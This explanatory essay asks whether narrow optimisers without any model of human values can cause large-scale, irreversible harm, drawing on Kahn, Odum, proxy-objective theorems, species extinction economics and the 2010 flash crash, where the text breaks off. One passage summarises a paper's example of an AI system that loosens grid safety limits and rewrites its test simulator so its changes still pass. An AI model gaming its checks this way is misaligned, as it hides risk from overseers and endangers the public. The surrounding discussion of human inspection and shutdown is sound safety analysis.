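# Can narrow optimisers with no model of human values cause large-scale, irreversible harm?

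## The claim, and the arguments for and against it

A narrow optimiser is software that chooses actions to raise a fixed, measurable target in one domain and represents nothing else that people value. Such programs open irrigation valves, sell shares, suggest rents and arrange the posts in a news feed. They have no general intelligence and cannot plot against anyone. One argument is that they can still do vast and lasting damage to the environment or a society, because they make enormous numbers of decisions that look harmless one at a time. The opposing argument is that prices, courts and regulators correct the damage long before it becomes that severe.

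An irrigation controller is about as simple as a narrow optimiser gets. A sensor measures soil moisture, and when the reading falls below a level the farmer has chosen, the controller opens a valve. The rule is fixed and its target is damp soil. The program contains no information about the aquifer that supplies the water.

An order-execution program is more sophisticated. When a fund wants to sell a large block of shares, the program splits the order into small pieces and sends them to the market over some hours, adjusting their size and timing to how much other people are trading. It reacts only to the conditions in its formula, which may not include whether the other traders can absorb the sale.

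To build a learned ranking system, engineers pick a quantity, such as the chance that a user will click or comment, and train a statistical model on a huge record of past reactions to predict it. The system then shows each user the items with the highest predictions. Nobody writes the ranking rule, and no engineer can read it off the model's internal numbers, but the target is still a count of reactions.

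Such a target is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for everything that the users or society want. An unmentioned attribute is anything people value that the proxy leaves out. A model of human values is an internal representation of what people care about. The irrigation controller has none. The ranking system is a harder case because it models people in great detail, but it models only what they will click. A prediction that someone will click on a post doesn't include whether they will be glad to have seen it.

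A system can also have a model of human values without being guided by it. A large language model can explain sensibly why forests matter, but if a company uses it only to sell more beef, that ability does nothing to protect forests. The risk depends on whether the things left out of the objective affect the choice of action. Narrow optimisers are the clearest case because those things have no effect on what they choose.

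Harm is "large-scale" here if it reaches a region, a whole market, an ecosystem or a population, well beyond the system's own users. It is "irreversible" if nobody can undo it within a human lifetime at any realistic cost. Compensation does not undo a harm unless it restores what was lost, as when an investor gets his money back. A death is therefore irreversible even if the family receives a payment.

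### The argument, step by step

1. Targets omit things of value.
2. Each decision does little harm, so nobody has much reason to stop it.
3. The decisions are numerous, fast and similar.
4. The harms add up, or they push something past a threshold, a level beyond which a system changes state and does not return when the pressure stops.
5. Nobody is responsible for the total.
6. Correction comes too late.

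If all six hold, narrow optimisers can cause large-scale, irreversible harm, but some of the six are easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone disputes that targets omit things, and a formal result on incomplete objectives gives conditions under which optimising such a target far enough leaves people worse off. But omission alone proves little, since a kitchen timer also omits nearly everything and doesn't cause large-scale harm.

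Similarity between optimisers matters more to the argument than it first appears to. When a thousand farmers water by eye, they make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a thousand copies of one controller make the same mistake on the same day. Speed matters because it leaves people less time to notice a mistake.

The fifth step usually involves an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-makers and isn't included in the price. The argument depends most on the sixth step, because someone can accept that small harms accumulate and that the software doesn't account for them, yet still expect a lawsuit or a price rise to stop them. The most extreme version of the argument is the accumulative hypothesis that many modest disruptions from AI eventually cause a collapse.

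### Small decisions before software

The pattern predates the software. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, named it in his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where Cornell is. In Futility Closet's retelling, *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way into town in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, plane or bus when they could. Ticket sales stopped covering the cost, the railway closed the line, and the commuters were dismayed.

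Neither the travellers nor the railway had acted foolishly. A traveller who took the bus on a fine day in June was deciding about one trip, and one more train ticket could not have saved the railway. The railway had to decide whether to keep the service at all, and it decided by adding up ticket sales. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose option x, the market makes decision X, equal to 100x, but the same hundred people might not have voted for X if someone had asked them. He wrote that the consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises ...".

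Kahn also proposed asking each resident how much he would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledge is more than he actually spent on tickets, then to that extent the market has taken away something he wanted and would have paid for. Kahn found that his own pledge would have been larger than his spending, but one person's answer doesn't show whether all of Ithaca's pledges together would have covered the railway's costs.

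The teaching site Living Economics describes a further part of Kahn's argument that matters more for irreversibility, which is that each choice changes the terms of later choices. As passengers left for cars and aeroplanes, the railways found it harder to attract capital and competent managers. The service got worse, and driving became the sensible choice even as congestion grew. Desirable alternatives can disappear permanently this way. In the site's thought experiment, a visitor from space offers people the car, 75 years ago, in exchange for 40,000 lives a year, global warming, endless commuting and suburban sprawl. People might have accepted, since a great many like cars, but they never got to make that choice as a single decision.

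The Ithaca railway story doesn't quite fit the argument about software, because every traveller knew what he himself valued and the line still closed. The narrow scope of each decision is therefore enough to cause this sort of harm, even when the decision-makers have values. Software makes such decisions more numerous, faster and more uniform. It also removes a weak restraint, because a commuter who worries about the railway may buy a ticket out of loyalty and an execution program never will.

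William Odum's *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) applied Kahn's idea about markets to ecosystems. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland. No one planned this loss. People converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and no public body considered whether the coast should keep its marshes. In Florida, separate decisions to add another drainage canal, road, retirement village or well for Miami's drinking water reduced the flow of surface water into Everglades National Park, which made droughts worse and fires unnaturally hot. The air in Los Angeles became polluted through thousands of decisions to add a factory or a family car. Odum attributed the decline of nearly every endangered species to similar small decisions, and described fishermen who each took one more green turtle although they knew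 the species was threatened.

Higher levels of government are supposed to catch what the lower levels miss. Odum gave several reasons why they often don't. Agencies get delayed by their own procedures and leave the matter to the lower levels by default. A planner finds it easier, and politically safer, to rule on a single tract of land than to write a policy for a whole region. Grants and academic tenure reward work on short-term problems, so few scientists study the entire system and few can warn anybody. Odum's remedy was to train scientists, planners and politicians to see whole systems, though he did not expect it to achieve much.

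Odum's essay is two pages long and argues only from examples. Its claim that the public would have chosen to preserve the marshes is a guess, which he marks with a "probably". Some of the harms he described have since been reduced. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972 and took the bald eagle off its list of threatened species in 2007. Many humpback whale populations have grown back since commercial hunting stopped. Los Angeles has far cleaner air than it had in the 1950s, despite having many more cars. But the Everglades remain damaged a quarter of a century after Congress approved a plan to restore them, and a marsh remains lost once a housing estate is built on it. The examples are good evidence that small decisions add up to big ones, but mixed evidence on whether correction comes too late.

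### What "individually harmless" can mean

Calling a decision harmless might mean that it does no harm, that it does too little harm for anyone to notice, or that it almost certainly does nothing but has a slight chance of causing something terrible. Philosophers have debated for about forty years which description fits, and the answer affects what a designer ought to do.

Their standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As the philosopher Julia Nefsky describes it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a victim is wired to a shock machine whose dial has a thousand settings, and a thousand torturers each turn the dial up by one notch. The victim cannot tell any setting from the next, but at the last one he is in agony. Each torturer can say, apparently truthfully, that the pain would have been just as bad if he had not turned the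 dial.

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answered that in real cases of this kind most acts make no difference and an occasional act makes a large one. He imagined a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, which causes another 25 birds to suffer, so the expected harm is one bird's suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because if every T purchases trigger an order for T birds, the expected harm per purchase is (1/T) × T = 1. The same arithmetic applies to software decisions. If every thousandth decision triggers a loss of 1,000 units, each decision carries an expected loss of one unit and so is not harmless.

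Kagan considered the complication that a buyer can trigger an order without changing how many crates are ordered. Suppose that 67 people buy a chicken today. The butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of the 67 had stayed at home. That holds even for the fiftieth buyer, whose purchase triggered the second order, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. One purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, in which case any one of the buyers could have prevented the last crate from being ordered. A shopper who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position, so the expected harm does not change.

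In the torturers case, no notch on the dial looks like a trigger. Kagan argued that the case, as Parfit describes it, is impossible. At setting 0, the victim would say he is not in pain. If no setting felt any different from the one before it, he would have to say the same at every setting up to 1,000, where he is in agony. So at least one notch must change how he feels. The change may be slight; perhaps he now reports mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Some torturers therefore do cause harm, and since none of them knows whether he is one of these, the reasoning about expected harm applies to them all.

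Nefsky replied to Kagan the same year with an objection based on vagueness. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains the ancient puzzle of the heap, or sorites, in which one grain of wheat is not a heap, adding a single grain never seems to make one, and yet heaps exist. If "worse pain" is vague in the same way, there may be no particular notch at which the pain gets worse, and without such a trigger there is no probability to multiply by the size of the harm. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judged that Nefsky had exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but had not shown his conclusion to be false, and that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold somewhere. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2021) sides with Kagan on overfishing. It argues that there is some number of fish a village can take before the stock fails to recover,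 even if that number depends on luck and circumstance and nobody can know it.

That seems right for fish stocks and aquifers, but the doubt about the odds is more troublesome. Kagan's shopper knows nothing about the day's total. Kagan accepted that if she learned that exactly 66 other people would buy chicken, she could buy the 67th with no expected harm to any bird. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences. Philosophy, et cetera's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports part of his case, which is that supply chains contain buffers, and a person who learns about them can be confident that her own purchase is nowhere near a trigger. Nefsky has used the point to question whether people have much reason to act when they have only a tiny chance of making a difference, or a fair chance of making a tiny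 difference.

Parfit's puzzle requires a thousand people who each decide separately, but when one company runs the program, one designer decides for every run. She cannot defend her rule by saying that a single run does nothing, because she is deciding whether it should run ten million times, and the average harm per run is the right figure for that decision. The puzzle returns only when many firms each run their own program, or many farmers each buy their own controller.

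Responsibility is hard to place in that situation. Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky asks what puts an act in the set if it makes no difference to the harm. She also considers Christopher Kutz's answer, that people are accountable for the results of projects they knowingly join. But Kutz admits that drivers who warm the climate have not joined a project. Two rival firms whose programs happen to react to the same signal have not joined one either.

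### The case for correction

The argument against the claim starts from the observation that people tend to push back when they are harmed. It is stronger than people who worry about algorithms often acknowledge.

Economic feedback is correction through prices, competition, lost customers or lost profit. When a resource runs short, its price rises, and the higher price enters the optimiser's target directly. A program that minimises the cost of wiring a building will use less copper when copper is expensive, without needing to know what copper is or who else wants it. The price reflects other people's wants in the only form that a narrow optimiser can use. Competition also corrects these systems, because a firm whose software treats its customers badly loses them to a firm whose software does not.

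Where the harm falls on outsiders and isn't reflected in prices, the law can provide feedback through lawsuits, fines, rules and bans. Software ought to be easier to correct this way than people are. A company can change one line of code and have every copy behave differently the next morning, whereas nobody could have retrained the commuters of Ithaca. The software's target is written down, and its decisions usually leave a log that a court can demand. Society doesn't have to foresee every omission, as long as it notices the damage in time and then fixes the rule. Massachusetts began to protect its coastal marshes by law in the 1960s and Connecticut followed in 1969, both within the period Odum describes.

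The Montreal Protocol is the best example of correction on a planetary scale. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. They did not burn or poison anyone, and they were excellent by every measure their makers cared about. The unmentioned attribute was stratospheric ozone, which screens out ultraviolet light. No single can of hairspray did it detectable harm, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy it. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987. It originally required rich countries only to halve their output of CFCs, but amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not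 join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and almost all production of the original chemicals has ended.

The ozone hole only barely counts as reversible under the definition given above. The treaty came thirteen years after the warning, and CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2022 the treaty's scientific assessment panel projected that the ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066. The skin cancers caused by the hole are irreversible under the same definition. The gases that replaced CFCs spared the ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Their warming effect was a second omission, and governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016 to deal with it.

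Damage to the ozone layer could be corrected for four reasons. The harm was visible, because instruments on the ground and on satellites could measure the hole. It was attributable, because scientists could use chemistry to trace it to one family of man-made gases, and a small number of companies made nearly all of them. It was actionable, because those companies could develop substitutes and governments could regulate the companies. It was also slow enough that the correction lag, the time between the first detectable harm and an effective remedy, ended before the ozone layer passed a point of no return.

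Each of these can fail without the others. The few people who count a species can watch it decline slowly while no one has the power to stop the hundred landowners responsible. A market can fall and recover before any regulator begins investigating, although an exchange can prepare for that with a rule that halts trading automatically. Prices can also fail to limit the use of a resource that nobody owns, because nobody charges for it. A farmer who pumps from a shared aquifer pays for the electricity but not the water. Scarcity can even make overuse worse, because the price of a rare fish gives people a reason to catch it.

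Finally, the law works only if someone is willing to use it. The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* describes the state as both a potential resource and a threat to every industry, and explains how relatively small groups can obtain regulation that serves them. Although a narrow optimiser cannot lobby, its owner can, and has a motive to do so if they profit from the optimiser's omission of human values.

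### Four questions for a real case

Since the conditions for correction hold in some places and fail in others, neither argument wins in the abstract, and the dispute has to go to actual cases. Some of these involve software that made the harmful decisions itself. In others people cleared the land or bought the crop while software mostly watched, and such cases can show how well correction works but very little about optimisers. The same four questions apply to both:

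1. What did the software, or the people, optimise?
2. What did that target leave out?
3. What corrected the damage, and how fast?
4. What could nobody undo?

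## What happens when an objective leaves out part of what matters

Optimising for a target is likely to harm something the objective leaves out when both depend on the same limited supply. If two crops share one field's water and an optimiser counts the yield of only one, it will take water from the other, even though its code contains no instruction to do so. A kitchen timer does no harm to the things it ignores, because it doesn't use resources they depend on.

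*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically and works out when it leaves people worse off. The result is the best formal support for the claim that omissions are dangerous, and the conditions it depends on also show when the claim can fail.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, ..., s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. A utility function U(s) gives the value of the whole state and increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if cost(s) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute raises cost(s). Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

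The designer can't write down all of U. She picks J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and gives the optimiser a proxy that depends on those alone. The optimiser then changes the world a little at a time. If f(t) is the direction and speed of change at time t, the state at time t is the starting state plus the sum of all the changes so far:

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(v) dv

The optimiser must stay within feasible states and, in the long run, raise the proxy as high as feasible states allow. These are the only assumptions about how it works, so the results apply to crude methods as well as clever ones.

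By Theorem 1, if s(t) settles at some state s*, then every attribute k that the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor, s*ₖ = bₖ. If one of these attributes were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

This outcome isn't necessarily bad, because people may care little about the unmentioned attributes and gain a lot from the others. Theorem 2 addresses this possibility by introducing U.

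By Theorem 2, two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every number u, the set of states with cost(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. The second is that, for every u, every continuous, increasing proxy that uses only J of the L attributes (J < L), and every attribute k that the proxy leaves out, there is a number B such that, if bₖ < B, optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below u.

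Roughly, a compact set has an edge in every direction and includes its edges. Lowering an attribute always frees resources, so an optimiser could in principle keep lowering one attribute forever and use the freed resources to raise another without exceeding the budget. Compactness means that such a trade always turns bad eventually, however low the threshold u for "bad" is set.

The proof starts with the set of feasible states worth at least u. If this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Slightly lowering an unmentioned attribute in that state frees resources to raise a mentioned one, which produces a state with a higher score than any state worth u or more. An optimiser that keeps raising its score towards the maximum must therefore end up in states worth less than u. The theorem requires a low enough floor so that the unmentioned attribute can still be lowered.

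Diminishing returns are usually enough to make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility from devoting slightly more resources to it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂cost/∂sᵢ). If each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then, given some technical conditions, the set is compact. Without diminishing returns, the theorem can fail. Suppose that people value x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y alone. However little x is left, giving up a unit of it allows one more unit of y, which people value twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

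### Four attributes, with numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Facebook's ranking of posts by engagement in Myanmar is a real instance. In the example, the designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum of the four, U = A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model requires that A² + B² + C² + D² be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B.

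The system begins with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being start high. We chose the starting values below because the paper gives none. We also assume that A and B rise together, C and D fall together, and none of the four can go below zero.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility, U |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
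| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser makes people better off, because the starting state had too little revenue and engagement. Utility peaks at 20, the most this budget allows, then falls until people are worse off than when they started. The proxy rises throughout, so a company that watched only A + B would see only success. The last step is the worst trade, because the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 units in total, to raise the proxy by 0.14.

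Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help. Whichever two the designers count, the other two end at zero and utility ends at 14.1.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. In its popular wording, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In the table, A + B is a very good guide to utility up to the third row. After that it is a very poor one, because the optimiser has pushed the world into states where the same measure no longer tracks what people want.

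### How far the omitted thing can fall

Suppose that a law forbids the company to let C or D drop below 5. The optimiser pushes them down to 5, cannot raise A + B any further, and stops at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20. The best possible floor is 5, but any floor between 1 and 7 leaves people better off than at the start. A floor of 3 would leave utility at 18.8, and a floor of 6 would leave it at 19.5. A crude rule can therefore provide most of the benefit of a complete objective, as long as someone can measure C and D well enough to enforce it.

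The philosopher Neth's main criticism of Theorem 2, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), is that it shows only that optimisation would be disastrous if some floor were low enough, and real floors may not be. In his example, people value x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can go below zero and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The optimiser always ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If the world starts at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25 even though the optimiser has eliminated y, which Neth attributes to the lower bound.

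He also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. Compressing the utilities in his example onto a scale from 0 to 1 would not change how the states rank. The optimiser would do the same thing and people would dislike it just as much, but the theorem would no longer apply.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Theorem 1 is then enough to show that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have. He gives the example of a university department that maximises its count of publications. The department might gain by letting each paper become slightly less significant, but if any number of papers with no significance would be worse than the status quo, it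 will eventually end up worse off than it started. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The table's example ends below its start without meeting it, since a state with C at zero and the other three at 5.8 would be worth 17.3.

Actual Balance is also much easier to check in a real case than compactness. Checking it means judging whether any amount of the target could make up for having none of the omitted thing. The answer seems clear for forests or drinking water, but people might disagree about the variety of posts in a news feed.

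Both theorems are about the long run, but they don't specify how long that is or establish whether the loss is permanent. In the model, a new proxy could take the system back from (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 5, 5). The result supports the claim that narrow optimisers can do serious harm, but whether that harm is irreversible depends on the attribute itself, as when the loss is the extinction of a species.

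### Two remedies and what they assume

The first remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to limit the optimiser's impact. If it has to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, and the proxy matches people's values for the remaining attributes, then any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But the designer then has to protect a large set of things that she failed to list in the first place. The remedy can also prevent any improvement. In the four-attribute example, holding C and D at 7 uses up 98 of the 100 units in the budget, so A and B are stuck at 1 and utility stays at 16.

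The other remedy is for a person to inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off. This doesn't help against an arbitrary optimiser, which might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy before the first inspection, so the best policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, one that lowers an unmentioned attribute only when doing so raises the proxy. They also make a fairly standard assumption of diminishing returns (U is concave and the cost function is convex).

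Given those assumptions, the person should build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity. Theorem 3 shows that, near the current state, any increase in such a proxy also increases utility. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so at the start it is 1/2 for A and B and 1/14 for C and D, and maximising A + B is the right choice. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 1/10, and the company should have switched the optimiser off then instead of leaving it running.

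The guarantee holds only if the optimiser moves only a little between inspections and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to revise it. Combining the two remedies, so that the proxy contains just the most and least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed, makes the process converge on the best feasible state.

Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. Identifying the most sensitive attributes requires measuring all of them and knowing how utility responds to each, but designers use proxies because they can't measure these things. He suggests a weaker procedure of running the best available proxy, watching whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stopping if it is getting worse. This requires much less information, but it fails if the damage shows up late or if something else is causing the decline.

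### When the owner profits from exhaustion

Prices can fail to revise the proxy even when a resource has an owner who bears every loss in its value. Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed this in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973).

Suppose someone owns a stock of whales worth 100, harvesting costs almost nothing, and the stock never grows by more than 5% a year. Other investments return 10% a year. If the owner harvests only the growth, the income is at most 5 a year forever. If the owner kills every whale now and invests the money, the income is 10 a year forever, so extinction pays at least twice as well as conservation. The same incentive applies to any resource that renews itself slowly, including some groundwater.

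A program that maximised the owner's profit would recommend hunting the whales to extinction, and so would a competent human accountant. The objective includes the whales only as a source of income and omits whatever else people value about them. The owner might preserve the stock if they expected the price to rise by around 5% a year, because population growth and the higher price would together match the return on the other investments.

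The main reply is that harvesting becomes more expensive as a species gets rarer. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, responded to a model by the economist Vernon Smith in which extinction could be the best plan for a slow-growing species. Sinn argued that this conclusion depended on an unrealistic assumption about fishing. When fish are scattered across the sea, each fisherman's catch depends on how many fish there are per square mile, so the cost of catching one more fish rises without limit as the stock thins. At some point it exceeds the price and fishing stops. As a made-up example, suppose a day's work costs 20 and lands one fish for each unit of stock. At a stock of 100, each fish costs 0.20 to catch, and at a stock of 20, it costs 1. If fish sell for 1 each, nobody has a reason to reduce the stock below 20.

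This is the favourable case for economic feedback, but Sinn gave two exceptions. Some fish, such as the Peruvian anchovy, gather in schools, and catching them may stay cheap down to the last one. Other species have a minimum viable population, below which they die out even if people leave them alone. If that minimum is 30 and fishing becomes unprofitable only at 20, the rising cost stops the fishing too late to save the species.

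Later results differ on how much the discount rate matters. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser) found that when the benefit of a harvest isn't simply proportional to its size, a discount rate above the growth rate leads to extinction only if the stock is already small. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) showed that if a species has a minimum viable population, a sole owner with a small enough stock does best to harvest it to extinction, whatever the discount rate. Together, these results suggest that Clark's result is less general than it first appears, but also that an owner who would have conserved a large stock may have good financial reasons to destroy a small one.

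### How long correction can take

When there is a threshold like the minimum viable population, we can calculate how fast a correction must be. In our own example, a stock begins at 100 and collapses if it falls below 80. The harm becomes detectable at 88, which is when the correction lag starts.

The longest safe lag is the gap between the alarm and the threshold, here 8 units, divided by the yearly loss. If the stock loses 1 unit a year, the longest safe lag is 8 years. The stock survives a lag of 5 years, which leaves 83 units, but not a lag of 10, which leaves 78. If the stock loses 2 units a year, the longest safe lag is 4 years, so it doesn't survive a lag of 5, which leaves 78 units.

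Suppose the loss of 1 unit a year comes from a thousand identical controllers, each taking a thousandth of a unit. If another thousand farmers buy the same controller, the safe lag falls from 8 years to 4, even though each controller does no more harm than before. A regulator who takes 5 years to act, which used to be fast enough, would now be too slow.

In the same calculation, with a loss of 2 units a year and a lag of 5 years, the stock survives if the alarm sounds at 91 instead of 88. Detecting harm earlier therefore has the same effect as responding faster, provided that someone acts on the alarm. But real thresholds are rarely known in advance, and a regulator who doesn't know whether the stock collapses at 80 or at 60 will find it hard to justify an expensive remedy at 88.

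### Whether it takes a capable optimiser

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. They study an AI system that has a fixed objective, judges its actions purely by their outcomes and knows its environment well enough to find the best plan. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what the best uninformed system would achieve. An untrained neural network that acts aimlessly and accomplishes nothing is an example of an uninformed system.

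Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × d

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome on request, averaged over the environments it might face, and d grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The designer has to identify an acceptable outcome, and because the system probably can't achieve any given outcome, she also has to list an enormous number of alternatives. Marklund and colleagues estimate that, for a system that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

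In the paper's example, such a system works at an electricity company, where its objective is to reduce outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout, but the system rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. A less capable system would struggle to get any change to the code accepted. The paper's last theorem, "Goldilocks' law", says that under a mild condition even a poorly informed objective can do some good if the designer restricts the system's capabilities enough.

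The first theorem relies on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people who know that a blackout in one town is bad can infer that a blackout in the next town would be bad too. A second version allows outcomes to fall into groups of equal value, but still assumes that learning the value of one group reveals nothing about the others. The results also require the designer to fix the objective in advance, and the paper recommends updating it continually instead.

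An optimiser needs less skill to cause harm when the most direct way to reach its target is itself damaging. Rewriting a simulator takes ingenuity, but emptying an aquifer takes only pumps, and a thousand crude controllers can do it as thoroughly as one sophisticated controller. If Marklund and colleagues are right, narrow optimisers should mostly be safe because they are nowhere near capable enough to find harmful plans that take ingenuity. However, the harmless baseline in their paper is a system that can do very little, whereas an irrigation controller is already connected to a valve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't require intelligence, only that something keeps increasing the proxy until it can go no higher.

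Even in a simple setting, a small error in the objective can cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a tiny artificial world with a final goal that brings a large reward and an intermediate step on the way to it. In this example, the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate step a twentieth of the final reward. Reaching the goal commits the system to a very long wait afterwards, so it earns the highest average score by staying at the intermediate step forever and never reaching the goal. This is a severe failure by the designer's standards, but it only makes the system useless, which is far from large-scale harm.

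Including every attribute that matters in the objective isn't enough to prevent these failures. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can include them all and still trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant system's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, the system might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper's general result concerns states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If any of these states is worth η or less to people, then optimising some proxy that rewards every attribute will lead to a state worth η or less.

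The four-attribute example behaves the same way. If the company's proxy counts diversity and well-being at a tenth of their true worth, the system settles near (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) and utility falls from 16 to about 15.5. A company could therefore truthfully say that its algorithm takes well-being into account even if the algorithm makes people worse off.

Cross and colleagues also prove that a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still be catastrophic. In their railway example, a system controls two switches with four possible combined settings. The proxy agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. They show that in a continuously varying world such a proxy exists however close the match is, because a narrow spike in the proxy's score can always be added at the worst state. They admit that training would not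 naturally produce this spike, and their theorems do not establish how likely catastrophic proxies are. The results also apply in the limit of unlimited optimising power. An optimiser too weak to find the spike would be unaffected by it, so the theorems do more to explain the worry about very powerful systems than to support the claim about narrow ones.

### One optimiser or many

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single optimiser and a single person, who has one settled utility function and can switch the optimiser off. They leave how to combine many people's preferences to future work. Neth notes that the model also leaves out uncertainty, strategic interaction and any change that the optimiser didn't cause.

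Having many optimisers could make things better. If one firm's software works to increase A + B and another's works equally hard to increase C + D, neither prevails and the world may stay fairly balanced. Environmental groups, trade unions and rival companies all push for things that other targets omit.

Competition could also make things much worse, because the remedies depend on a person who can stop the whole process. Suppose two companies run the recommendation system in the table, and one stops at (5, 5, 5, 5), where its revenue and engagement add up to 10, while the other carries on to 14.1. If investors reward the higher number, the responsible company loses money for stopping at the right point. When both companies draw on a shared resource, the other can take whatever one leaves, so restraint by one may not even slow the loss.

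Optimisers can also react to each other. The model leaves this out because it has only one optimiser, and nothing else in it changes the world. In a financial market, a sale by one trading program moves the price that a hundred others use to decide their trades, and their sales then move the price that the first program uses.

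## Automated selling in the flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by more than 5% in a few minutes, although no news could explain the fall. Most prices had recovered by three o'clock. The official investigation centred on a program with the routine task of selling futures for a mutual fund company.

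The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in May 2010 and *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

### The order

The seller was Waddell & Reed, which owned a large portfolio of shares and wanted protection in case their prices fell. It set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and its price usually moves slightly before share prices do.

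The company used an execution program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The formula included neither price nor time, so a 5% fall in price would not change the target. On an earlier occasion, the same company had used human traders alongside programs that factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May, selling that many took about 20 minutes. People therefore chose to leave out price and time even though they had a better method available.

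### Minute by minute

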